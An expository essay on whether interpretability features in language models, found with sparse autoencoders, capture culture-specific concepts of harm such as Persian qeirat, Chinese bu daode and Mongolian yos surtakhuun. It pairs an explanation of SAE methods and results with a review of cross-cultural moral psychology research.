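# Culture-specific concepts of harm and the features language models share across languages

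## Shared features in language models and four ways a harm concept can be missing

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most well-known models learn largely from English text. Researchers can now break a model's internal activity into components called features, each of which responds to one recognisable kind of content, such as slurs, threats, unfair treatment or lies. A feature that responds to the same content in many languages is a shared feature. A filter built on shared features could in principle catch abuse in languages for which nobody has collected examples.

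However, communities differ over what counts as harm. A local harm concept is a notion of injury, offence or wrong that one community has a word and rules for, and that another lacks or defines differently. It is still unclear whether the features found so far cover such concepts or replace them with an Anglophone norm, meaning a judgement or boundary typical of English-speaking societies. The answer partly depends on what it would mean for a concept to be missing.

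The made-up Persian sentence *Vaqti be khāharash towhin kardand, be qeiratash bar khord* means roughly "when they insulted his sister, it struck his qeirat". (Persian doesn't mark gender here, so "his" could also be "her".) Dehghani, Atari and Graham, in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, describe qeirat as the guarding of female kin, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. So the sentence reports an injury both to the sister and to her brother, who had a duty to protect her. A reader who knows only English norms may well see only the insult to the sister.

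Which features should respond when a model reads this? Some candidates:

- a feature for insults
- a feature for siblings or family
- a feature for anger or wounded pride
- features for Persian as such, its script and grammar
- a feature for qeirat itself

A model might handle the sentence well without a feature for qeirat, by using a combination of the other features. Understanding why, and what a researcher could conclude from finding no such feature, requires knowing where features come from.

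### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, this list has 2,560 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, so researchers tend to work from two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The second is that a model can use many more directions than an activation has entries, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

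A feature is such a direction. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation **x** and computes how active each feature *i* is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

In words: multiply the activation, entry by entry, with a list of weights that belongs to feature *i*, add up the products, add a constant, and replace any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

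$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *F* is the number of features in the dictionary and **b** is a constant vector. The rebuilt activation only approximates the original. Training adjusts the weights so as to make this loss small on average over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

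The squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction measures the SAE's reconstruction error. The sum that follows penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token, so a person can examine the few that remain. JumpReLU SAEs, a newer type, set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and still train with a penalty on active features. TopK SAEs don't use the penalty, because they keep only the *k* most active features on each token. Both types encode and decode much like the SAE described here.

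The loss is an average over the SAE's training text, so a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens hardly lowers it. In a mainly English corpus, this applies to qeirat but not to insults, which are much more common.

### Harm features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

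Some features related to harm respond to racist slurs, to slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity, or to racist claims about crime. Others respond to subtler material, such as discussion of whether women should hold power or of the fact that most nurses are women. Several respond to deception, including one for people who pretend to do things or lie about what they have done. A more general harm feature is active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, this feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal.

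The team also tested whether features influence what the model writes. They clamped individual features, holding each at an artificial value while the model ran. Without clamping, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with a mixture of "she" and "he". With the feature for gender bias in professions at five times its maximum, it used "she" and added remarks about nursing as a historically female profession. With a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, the output alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation for it.

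There is much less evidence about languages. The paper's abstract calls the features multilingual, but the paper explicitly tests only one, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The test used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. The paper also mentions features for the word "bridge" and for the names of particular bridges that respond across languages. It reports no comparable test for slurs, bias or deception, and none in Persian. This gap matters because what counts as an insult can differ between languages, while the bridge is the same object in all of them.

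The SAEs were trained only on text, yet the bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, and a feature for backdoors in computer code responded to pictures of hidden cameras. This suggests that some features represent a fairly abstract idea rather than a set of words, but it doesn't show whose version of the idea they represent.

Another limit is that Scaling Monosemanticity has better evidence for the specificity of its features than for their sensitivity. Specificity means that when a feature is strongly active, the concept is present. The evidence for this is good, and comes from having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. Sensitivity means that the feature responds whenever the concept is present, so whether a harm feature covers qeirat is a question about sensitivity. The paper found this harder to quantify, mainly because it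 is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and offered its test in six languages only as a basic check.

Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the mere existence of a feature. A feature for deception could be present in a model that only represents what lies are, one that can lie, or one that does lie. Similarly, a feature that responds to a Persian slur would show that the model represents something about the slur, but not whether or how this affects its answers.

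### Word, boundary and weight

Whether a concept is missing depends on whether "having" it means having the word, the boundary or the weight. The word here is qeirat, also spelled gheirat. The boundary is which acts count. *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations* (Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava, 2023) found that Iranian adults feel gheirat when someone harms or insults those they must protect, when a partner betrays them, and when a third person intrudes. The weight is how much the matter counts in judging the people involved. In the same study, men who showed gheirat made a mostly good impression, while women who showed it made a mostly bad one.

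A model can represent a concept's word, its boundary or its weight without the others. A feature might respond to the word qeirat wherever it occurs, even in a dictionary entry, but not to a story about an insulted sister that never uses the word. That feature represents the word but not the boundary. English has no single word for qeirat, but an English novel can describe each of the situations that provoke it, and a model trained on such novels might respond to them as a group. A feature could also respond to the right stories but have no effect on the model's answer when a user asks whether the brother was justified in his anger. Lists of the texts that most activate a feature mainly reveal the word, and part of the boundary if the texts are varied enough. To learn about weight, a researcher has to intervene on the feature and check whether the model's judgements change.

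### Four cases of absence

Suppose a researcher runs the Persian sentence through a model and finds an active feature for insults but none for qeirat. At least four situations would produce this result.

The model may not have learned the concept. For example, a nickname may mark a family as low-caste in one district, where people say it but almost never write it down. If the nickname is not in the training text, no tool will find it in the model. Researchers have to test the model as a whole, by asking it questions in the local language and by training classifiers on its complete activations rather than on SAE features. One clear success refutes the claim that the concept is missing. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model's responses will be weaker for all concepts in a language or script with little training text. To separate this coverage effect from a gap in the particular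 concept, a fair test compares the concept with ordinary words that are just as rare in the same language.

A harm concept can also be missing because the SAE has not extracted it, even though the model has learned it. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended largely on how often the concept occurred in the training data. The chance was even when that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With about 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with something like a billion live features for an even chance of inclusion.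 This relationship was derived from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, all of them single and fairly unambiguous words, so it is at best a rough guide to moral vocabulary.

They add that a combination of other features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, and features for insult, sister and a duty to protect might together pick out qeirat. To show that the SAE has lost the concept, a researcher therefore needs to find that a classifier can recognise qeirat from the full activation but not from the SAE's features alone.

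Such losses may be more likely when the SAE is trained only on English. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that such an SAE represents rare language-specific features weakly or loses them altogether. They trained matching SAEs on English Wikipedia and on Wikipedia in 21 languages, then used the features to push a model's output into a chosen language. Their results give the argument only modest support. At layer 14 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAE produced the intended language in 54% of translations and the English-only one in 52%. At layer 13 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the English-only SAE produced the intended language more often, 62% to 58%, though its translations were worse.

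Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, got the intended language in under 1% of translations at that layer, and its features separated languages less well than the raw activations did. So an SAE can lose a distinction that the model makes. English training text cannot be the whole cause, because the English-only SAEs did much better. Al Ghussin and colleagues also point to Llama Scope's design. Their experiments tested the choice of output language, not harm concepts, and the 21 languages did not include Persian.

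A third possibility is that the SAE has extracted the concept but the feature is not shared across languages. It might activate on Persian stories of violated qeirat but not on an English retelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which covers fifteen languages including Hindi, Thai and Turkish, gives some reason to expect such features. Anyone who keeps only features that are active in many languages will discard this one, and the concept will then look missing. Testing for this requires comparing one feature's activity on matched texts in different languages. The comparison should include Persian passages unrelated to qeirat, because a feature that merely responds to Persian script would otherwise be mistaken for one that represents qeirat.

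In the remaining case, the feature is shared across languages but has English boundaries. This case is the most awkward because it looks like success on the usual measures. For example, a feature for possessive or controlling behaviour might respond in every language. On the Persian sentence, it would respond to the brother's anger, but no active feature would represent the insult to his sister as an injury to him. Translating English test sentences into Persian will not expose the problem, because the translations keep the English choice of examples. A larger dictionary may not help either. A better test would use borderline acts described in text first written in Persian, along with Persian speakers' judgements about which acts count as harm. The researcher could then check whether the feature divides the acts where the speakers do.

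These cases can occur together. A dictionary might contain both a Persian-only feature for qeirat and a shared feature for controlling behaviour. The question is then which of them affects the model's answer.

### Language-specific features and reconstruction error

A language-specific feature is one that is active mostly in one language. It is part of what remains once shared features are set aside, and that makes it easy to confuse with another remainder, the reconstruction error, which is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Written out in full, an activation is

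$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{\text{shared}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{\text{language-specific}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Features are shared across languages to different degrees, so calling them either shared or language-specific simplifies a little. Language-specific features are entries in the dictionary, so a researcher can look up the texts that activate them and can clamp them. The error **x** − **x̂** has no such entries. The concept of qeirat is extracted but not shared if its signal is in a Persian-only feature. If the signal is in the error, the concept is not extracted, and sorting features by language will not find it.

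The error is also partly systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted about half of the error vector with a linear function of the original activation, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They think the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the rest contains fewer of them. They also found that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Their text came from the Pile, a mainly English collection, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to Persian.

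The size of the error depends heavily on the SAE. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured fidelity at the last token of a prompt, as one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope. At 0.26, the error is about three quarters as long as the activation, so the lack of a qeirat feature in such an SAE would be very weak evidence about the model.

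High reconstruction fidelity does not guarantee that a small set of SAE features can reproduce a signal in the model. In Gemma-3-4B, Qian and Scherrer copied a single activation from a translation into English into a run that should have produced another language. At the layer where this began to work, 76% to 97% of outputs came out in English. They then tried to get the same effect by removing and adding a small set of SAE features that they had checked by hand for the languages involved. The SAE reconstructed activations almost completely, but the share of English outputs stayed at its original 0% to 5%. They therefore warn that a null result does not show that a signal is absent.

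That signal concerned the output language, and nobody has shown that the error also carries a harm concept. If it does, clamping experiments on harm features would have trouble detecting it. In the procedure Templeton and colleagues used, the researcher changes the reconstruction and then adds the error back unaltered, so anything the error contains about qeirat remains when the features are switched off.

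## Fairness and immorality in languages other than English

Differences between concepts are easier to miss when a dictionary offers a translation than when a word, such as qeirat, has no English equivalent. Dictionaries pair "fair" with French *juste* and German *gerecht*, and "immoral" with Chinese *bu daode* (不道德), but speakers of different languages may apply the paired words to different acts. A feature that responds to both words in a pair would look shared, and an English label such as "unfairness" would hide any difference in how the words are used.

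### Wierzbicka on "fair" and "just"

In *English* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that fairness is a modern English concept with no exact equivalent in any other language. Many English speakers take it to be universal. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, included it in a list of human universals.

Wierzbicka defines words by breaking them down into very simple ones, such as "good", "bad", "people" and "want", which she believes every language has. In outline, her definition of "that's not fair" has these parts:

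1. Someone did something bad, and other people would agree, because they think about some things in the same way.
2. People who want to do things together know that they can act in some ways but not in others, because the others would suffer for it.
3. They can expect that nobody will act in those other ways.
4. This person did so anyway, and people can therefore object: "you can't do things like this".

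So unfairness is a breach of rules that people accept when they choose to deal with one another. The definition doesn't specify the rules. Wierzbicka rejects the common idea that fairness means equality, since an only child can call a father strict but fair without a sibling to compare with. The rule "no television before homework" restricts the child, but it also binds the father, who can't justifiably refuse television once the homework is done. She also thinks it would be odd to call a trader in a Moroccan market unfair for quoting each customer a different price, because buyers and sellers there never accepted a rule of constant prices.

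Modern English speakers can also call a king just and a teacher fair, but hardly the reverse. Similarly, they call laws just and rules fair. According to Wierzbicka, this is because justice involves people with power over others, who punish wrongdoers and make up for the injury to victims, whereas fairness involves people who do things together under rules that bind all of them, whatever their rank.

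Other European languages divide these concepts differently. Polish *sprawiedliwy*, the usual translation of "just", also describes teachers and parents. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children what was not *juste*, they mentioned cheating at games and cutting unequal pieces of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. Piaget's English translator wrote "not fair", so English readers could easily think Piaget had studied fairness. Wierzbicka also found an English children's version of the Prodigal Son in which the son tells his father that it isn't fair for him to be his son anymore, instead of calling himself unworthy. Such translations are a problem when comparing a model's features on translated sentences, because the translator may already have replaced the original concept with the English one.

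Wierzbicka dates the modern concept of fairness to roughly the last three centuries. In eighteenth-century records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, "fair" was often a general word of praise, as in "a fair proof" or "a fair confession", phrases that English speakers no longer use. She says the modern sense of "unfair" spread in the nineteenth century. She tentatively suggests two sources. One is John Locke's political philosophy, in which free people consent to live under common rules. The other is the phrase "fair play", from which the idea of rules may have passed into the word "fair".

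She takes an example from Australia. Ann, an Aboriginal woman, asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her daughter has been ill and she needs food. Janet refuses because everyone has to shop in the morning, but gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann is unhappy because she regards Janet as a sister, and Janet has not behaved like one. Ann objects to being held to the same rule as everybody else, so a feature for unfairness might well be inactive on this story, even though she considers herself wronged.

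Wierzbicka makes a similar argument about the phrase "moral sense" in a 2007 article, summarised on NSM Approach, a website about her method. She says the phrase has no counterpart in Spanish, German or Chinese, and traces it from the British philosophers Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume, who drew on Locke, to Darwin. She thinks Richard Dawkins and Marc Hauser are interpreting human nature through an English concept when they describe a moral sense as an evolved trait of all human beings. Even if she is right about the phrase, German speakers may still have the capacity that Dawkins and Hauser describe.

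### Having the word and having the concept

James Surowiecki and the economist Bart Wilson argued publicly about this same gap between word and capacity in January 2009. In *The Atlantic*, Wilson used Wierzbicka's chapter to suggest that the concept of fairness may not exist in every culture. Surowiecki replied in *The New Yorker* that English has no single word for German *Schadenfreude*, yet nobody thinks that Americans take no pleasure in other people's failures. He also pointed to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. People in many countries reject low offers.

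Surowiecki was right about many places. Henrich (2000) lists studies in Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta, among other cities, in which the average offer was 40% to 50%. But Henrich's own experiments with the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, gave very different results. Wilson replied to Surowiecki that average offers range from 26% to 48% across cultures, and that changing the procedure within the United States produces nearly as wide a range, from 28% to 44%. This weakens any attempt to explain the variation by language.

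The linguist Mark Liberman followed the exchange in Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), and had so far seen no evidence that a player's language affects the game. He was also unconvinced by the argument that *gerecht* differs from "fair" because it can mean "just" or "equitable". English "fair" has several meanings too, as in "a fair amount", but English speakers don't confuse fairness with moderate quantities as a result.

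Liberman found an example of "fair play" about a century older than Wierzbicka's, and it wasn't about a game. In a fable by Robert Henryson, who died in 1506, a wolf asks a sheep whether giving him such a fright was fair play. A reader of the post who grew up speaking Slovenian offered *pošten* as an almost exact equivalent of "fair", but recalled that Slovenian children still shout the borrowed word *fer*. If that is right, children may borrow the English word even when their language already has the concept, so German's borrowing of "fair" is weaker evidence than it seems.

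Liberman still took Wierzbicka's work seriously, and pointed out that her argument is compatible with some sense of fairness in all human beings, or even in all social mammals. How people interpret that sense and how prominent it is both vary. Surowiecki's reply therefore counts against inferring that people who lack a word for fairness also lack the concern, but it doesn't show where they draw the boundaries of the concept. A player who rejects a low offer might see it as a broken rule, an insult or plain greed, and the game doesn't distinguish between these. Wierzbicka's evidence is mostly example sentences, dictionaries and her experience of living between Polish and English. Finding out where speakers draw a boundary requires asking many of them about the same acts.

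### Immoral and *bu daode*

In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues compared the English word "immoral" with the Chinese *bu daode*. They first checked the translation. Of 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong, 15 translated "immoral" as *bu daode*, and all 31 students in another group preferred it to a word closer to "evil".

In the first study, 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The team sorted 1,259 answers into 46 categories. Killing was among the ten most frequent categories for Canadians and Australians, but the Chinese participants almost never mentioned it. The reverse was true of spitting in the street.

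In case killing simply hadn't come to mind for the Chinese students, the second study gave 480 other students the same list of 26 acts and three labels for each: "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral and 42% called killing a person immoral. Among the Canadians and Australians, the figures were 11% and 81%. The other 58% of the Beijing students labeled killing "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students consider murder a matter for the law and too extreme to be about morality. They connect this with Confucian ethics, in which a person develops good character through courteous and fitting conduct in daily life.

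In the third study, 128 Americans and 315 people in mainland China labelled the same acts and rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was on six-point scales. Both groups rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful and more uncivilised than those they called merely wrong. The gap was larger in harm for the Americans (1.65 points, against 0.69 for incivility) and larger in incivility for the Chinese participants (0.84, against 0.36 for harm). Across the 26 acts, the share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harm rating. The share of Chinese participants who did so correlated at 0.27 with the harm rating and 0.83 with the incivility rating.

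Students in Hong Kong answered in Chinese and used the same word as students in Beijing, but their answers fell about halfway between those from Beijing and those from the West, so the word alone can't explain the difference. For the same reason, a feature that responds to *bu daode* in Chinese text may not have one boundary that suits everyone who writes Chinese.

Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for a better Chinese translation of "immoral" than *bu daode*. They asked people in the United States, Lithuania and mainland China to list either immoral or uncultured acts. In China, seven of the ten acts most often listed as *bu daode* were also among the ten most often listed as *bu wenming* (不文明), "uncultured". In the United States, only stealing appeared in both top tens.

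They then tested two more Chinese terms with new participants. For *bu lunli* (不倫理), which refers to the proper order of human relationships, participants named acts such as adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents, and only two of their top ten were also on the American list. For *bu hefa* (不合法), "illegal", four were: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. So the English word "immoral" covers acts that Chinese speakers describe with at least three terms, none of which is a full equivalent.

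Dranseika and colleagues would settle for the conclusion that the words don't match, but they think the concepts differ too. They mention another of their studies, in which participants judged descriptions of misconduct without seeing either word. Chinese participants treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. This result is better evidence about concepts than a list of examples because it doesn't depend on how "immoral" is translated.

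### *Yos surtakhuun* in Mongolia

Mongolians coined their word for morality, *yos surtakhuun*, at the beginning of the Soviet period to translate the European term, which reached them through Russian. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, or the proper Mongolian way of doing things. *Surtakhuun* means roughly "things that people have been taught".

Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked one group of Mongolians to list acts that are *yos surtakhuun* and another to list acts that are *yos surtakhuungui*, "immoral". (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a common description of the societies that psychologists study most.) Most of the 95 participants were students. Respect was the most frequent answer in the first group, at 41%, and disrespect in the second, at 33%. Only two people mentioned killing. The table compares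 the second group with the American and Chinese participants of Dranseika and colleagues.

| United States: "immoral" | Mainland China: *bu daode* | Mongolia: *yos surtakhuungui* |
|---|---|---|
| killing (82%) | being loud in public (49%) | disrespect (33%) |
| stealing (78%) | littering (47%) | lying (16%) |
| cheating (42%) | spitting (42%) | being a burden to others (16%) |
| rape (40%) | cutting in line (26%) | being uncultured (14%) |
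| lying (33%) | cheating (25%) | spitting and stealing (12% each) |

The Mongolian percentages are lower partly because the Mongolians gave only about three examples each, at the end of a longer questionnaire, while the Americans and Chinese gave about five.

Disrespect is a broader concept in Mongolian than in English. Mongolians also owe respect to the land, which in traditional belief belongs to local spirits, so pollution can count as disrespect. Being a burden (*gai bolokh*) includes causing other people trouble or even misfortune. A Mongolian friend of Berniūnas described lying as a form of disrespect too. If other Mongolians see it that way, then "lying" refers to the same act in the American and Mongolian columns but is considered a different kind of wrong in each.

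Berniūnas goes a little too far in concluding that Mongolians don't typically associate *yos surtakhuun* with harm or fairness. Stealing, violence, cheating and slander are all among the 17 most frequent answers in the "immoral" group, and a few people in the other group listed "not harming". The lists do show that these acts come to mind less readily than disrespect does, at least for young, educated Mongolians.

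### Harm as the basis of all moral judgement

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray hold the opposing view, the theory of dyadic morality. They argue that people everywhere judge acts by comparing them with a template in which an agent acts intentionally and a patient suffers. The more an act resembles the template, the more immoral it seems. The harm only has to be perceived, so cultures can disagree about right and wrong because they disagree about what causes suffering. According to the theory, anyone who condemns an act as immoral also sees it as harmful.

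Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015), in *The uncensored truth about morality*, illustrate this with British film regulation. A ban on pornography showing certain acts, including consensual spanking, took effect in December 2014. The regulator spoke of safeguarding children, and critics replied that the acts were harmless. Both sides argued about harm, although disgust at certain kinds of sex would also have been an obvious explanation for the ban. Gray and Schein also asked people, probably Americans, to list morally wrong acts, and most of the acts they listed were harmful.

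Buchtel and colleagues noted that the theory could explain their results if Chinese participants thought that spitting and littering harm society as a whole, and so considered them worse than harm to one person. In that case, the participants should have given high harm ratings to the acts they called immoral. But their harm ratings were only weakly related to whether they called an act immoral. Chinese and American participants also largely agreed on which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings. They disagreed mostly about how much harm matters to calling an act immoral. This is the strongest evidence against the dyadic account of cultural differences, because it uses the participants' own judgments of harm.

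It isn't decisive, however. The theory is about moral judgement, not the word *bu daode*. Most of the Beijing students who didn't call killing immoral still called it wrong, and the third study mainly compared two kinds of disapproval, "immoral" and "wrong". Harm might still separate the acts that people disapprove of from those they don't mind. People may also perceive harm intuitively without reporting it on a rating scale.

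The Mongolian lists are harder to use against the theory, since someone who suffers disrespect can count as a victim. But if every slight, nuisance and breach of manners is a harm, the theory becomes hard to refute. It also becomes less informative about models, because "harm" would no longer refer to a recognisable kind of content that a single feature could represent.

### Several foundations, and two kinds of fairness

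The original version of Moral Foundations Theory has five basic concerns, which its proponents consider universal: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). Researchers measure them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Critics asked for improvements to both the theory and the questionnaire, and Mohammad Atari and colleagues responded with *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), which aimed for a measure less dependent on Western populations.

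Their revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose three people harvest a field and one does most of the work. Equal shares satisfy equality, while shares based on work satisfy proportionality. Someone might say "that's not fair" about either division, and a single fairness score can't show which principle they have in mind.

This fits Wierzbicka's point that the word "fair" doesn't determine which rule applies. But the two approaches differ over what is universal. Atari and colleagues look for concerns that people in many populations have to different degrees, whether or not they have a word for each one. Wierzbicka would ask whether "fair" still means the same thing in a translated questionnaire. The theory also doesn't neatly cover the Chinese lists. Cutting in line could fall under fairness and spitting under purity, but being loud in public doesn't fit easily under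 any of the five foundations.

### Predictions about a shared feature

These theories are about people, so they yield predictions about a language model only if its features follow the distinctions people make when they write. Suppose they do, and a researcher finds a feature that responds to killing, theft and assault in English, Chinese and Mongolian text, and labels it "harm".

If Schein and Gray are right, this feature should also be active when a Chinese writer condemns spitting or a Mongolian writer condemns disrespect, because the writer perceives a victim. Local knowledge would determine what activates the feature, but one shared feature would be enough for all these cases. Reducing its activity should weaken the model's condemnation of all these acts. If the model still called spitting *bu daode* while the harm feature was inactive, that would count against the theory as an account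 of the model.

Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese and American participants largely agreed about harm, which makes a shared harm feature plausible. However, their results suggest that this feature would predict the model's use of "immoral" much better than its use of the Chinese *bu daode*, which should depend more on a feature for uncivilised behaviour. In Mongolian, Berniūnas's work suggests that a feature for disrespect should matter most. A researcher who only compared how strongly the harm feature responds to killing in each language might find near-perfect agreement and still know little about what the model treats as immoral in Chinese.

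Wierzbicka's analysis implies that a fairness feature learned mainly from English would respond to breaches of rules among people who cooperate. Researchers could test this with the examples from Piaget's children. If the feature responds to French stories of cheating and unequal shares, but not to stories of lying that French children call *pas juste*, it is shared across the two languages but follows the English concept of fairness. The model might also have a French-specific feature that covers all three. Surowiecki's and Liberman's replies give reason to run such tests even in languages that have no word for "fair", since a model could still represent unequal treatment in them.

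The revised Moral Foundations Theory predicts separate features for equality and proportionality, so a story about equal pay for unequal work should activate a different feature from a story about unequal pay for equal effort. If a single feature responds to both stories, either the model merges the two principles or the SAE is too small to separate them.

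## Honour, caste and offence as harms with local rules

Some harms depend on arrangements that only some societies have. For example, asking someone's surname can humiliate them only where surnames reveal caste. A reader who doesn't know about the arrangement may miss the harm, even in a good translation. The table gives simplified descriptions of four such harms.

| Harm | What counts as the injury | Who suffers it | What repairs it | Nearest English words, and what they leave out |
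|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated qeirat (Iran) | harm, insult or sexual advances to someone under a person's protection; betrayal by a partner | the protector, and often the protected person too | defending the person or confronting the offender, sometimes violently | "jealousy" leaves out the duty to protect; "honour" leaves out romantic betrayal |
| Affront to honour (US South) | an insult or challenge that makes a man look weak | the man, in the eyes of others | a retraction by the offender, or a show of toughness | "rudeness" leaves out the loss of standing |
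| Loss of face (parts of East Asia) | open criticism or refusal that ignores a person's position | the person, their group and sometimes the critic | a tactful gesture, often by a third person | "embarrassment" leaves out what others owe to the position |
| Caste humiliation (South Asia) | treating someone as low or polluting because of their birth | the person and others of the same caste | public acknowledgement, equal access, legal redress | "racism" leaves out ritual pollution; "snobbery" leaves out nearly everything |

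### Qeirat and *namoos*

Iranians use the word *namoos* for those whom a person has a duty to protect. *Emotional Reactions to Violations of Honor* (Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava, 2019) includes partners and relatives among them, but also valued things such as religion and country. In its examples, a person may feel qeirat when someone mocks or threatens a relative, or when a stranger catcalls, leers at or gropes a partner. They may also feel it when the partner is unfaithful or leers at somebody else, in which case the offender is the person they are supposed to protect. A feature for insults would respond to only a few of these situations. A feature for sexual harassment might respond to the catcalling, but it would represent only the wrong done to the woman.

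In a later study of 1,107 Iranian adults, Razavi and colleagues found that the typical experience of qeirat combines hostility and social fears with a sense of responsibility, insecurity and low self-worth. Insults to *namoos*, betrayal and intrusion by a third person each produced a different mix of feelings. The team found no support for the view, held by many Iranians, that qeirat is mainly a male experience. A feature that responded only to stories about angry brothers and husbands would therefore be too narrow to capture qeirat as Iranians experience it.

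In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani treat qeirat as a set of moral values rather than an emotion. In six studies with 1,945 participants, they tested a Persian translation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, compared Iranian with American answers, and interviewed Iranians about their values. They concluded that Iran has an additional moral foundation, which they needed the interviews to find because the questionnaire covers only the original five.

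The team also developed a 24-item scale to measure qeirat values. People who scored high on it tended to score high on loyalty, authority and purity too, and to be more religious. So qeirat might be a combination of concerns that the theory already includes, much as a model might represent it with a combination of features. One way to test this is to check whether qeirat scores still predict people's judgements after controlling for the other foundations.

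Qeirat has no English equivalent, so people who write about it in English tend to use related terms such as romantic jealousy or honour. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Complexities and Lessons in Researching Culture-Specific Experiences*, Pooya Razavi and several co-authors explain why his team didn't start from one of these terms. That would have given the team ready-made definitions and questionnaires, but also the assumption that qeirat is a kind of jealousy. The team interviewed people first, then kept the 25 of 60 emotion words in a standard questionnaire that seemed relevant to what the interviewees had described. They also wrote new questions about how people interpret the situation, because the existing ones were too limited. A researcher who labels a model's feature "jealousy" after reading a few examples makes the assumption that Razavi's team avoided.

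A model can represent qeirat without endorsing it. The norm that makes an insult to a sister serious can also make her own behaviour an offence, and families have killed women they accused of damaging the family's honour. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, warn that defining harm by a society's cultural values can conflict with fairness to marginalised groups within it. But a system that protects women from such violence also needs to represent the concept, because a threat made in the language of family honour may contain no openly violent words.

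### Dignity, face and honour

Psychologists often distinguish three kinds of culture by what a person's worth depends on. In a dignity culture, everyone has the same basic worth, and other people can't take it away. In an honour culture, worth depends on self-respect and reputation, so people can lose it and may have to defend it. In a face culture, worth depends on a person's position in a hierarchy and on others respecting that position.

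Suppose a wedding guest calls the groom's father a liar. The father may be angry in a dignity, honour or face culture, but staying silent damages his standing only in an honour culture, where it may suggest that the accusation is true or that he is too weak to answer it. In a dignity culture, he can ignore the guest without losing anything important. In a face culture, an open quarrel would make matters worse for everybody, and an older relative might step in to make peace.

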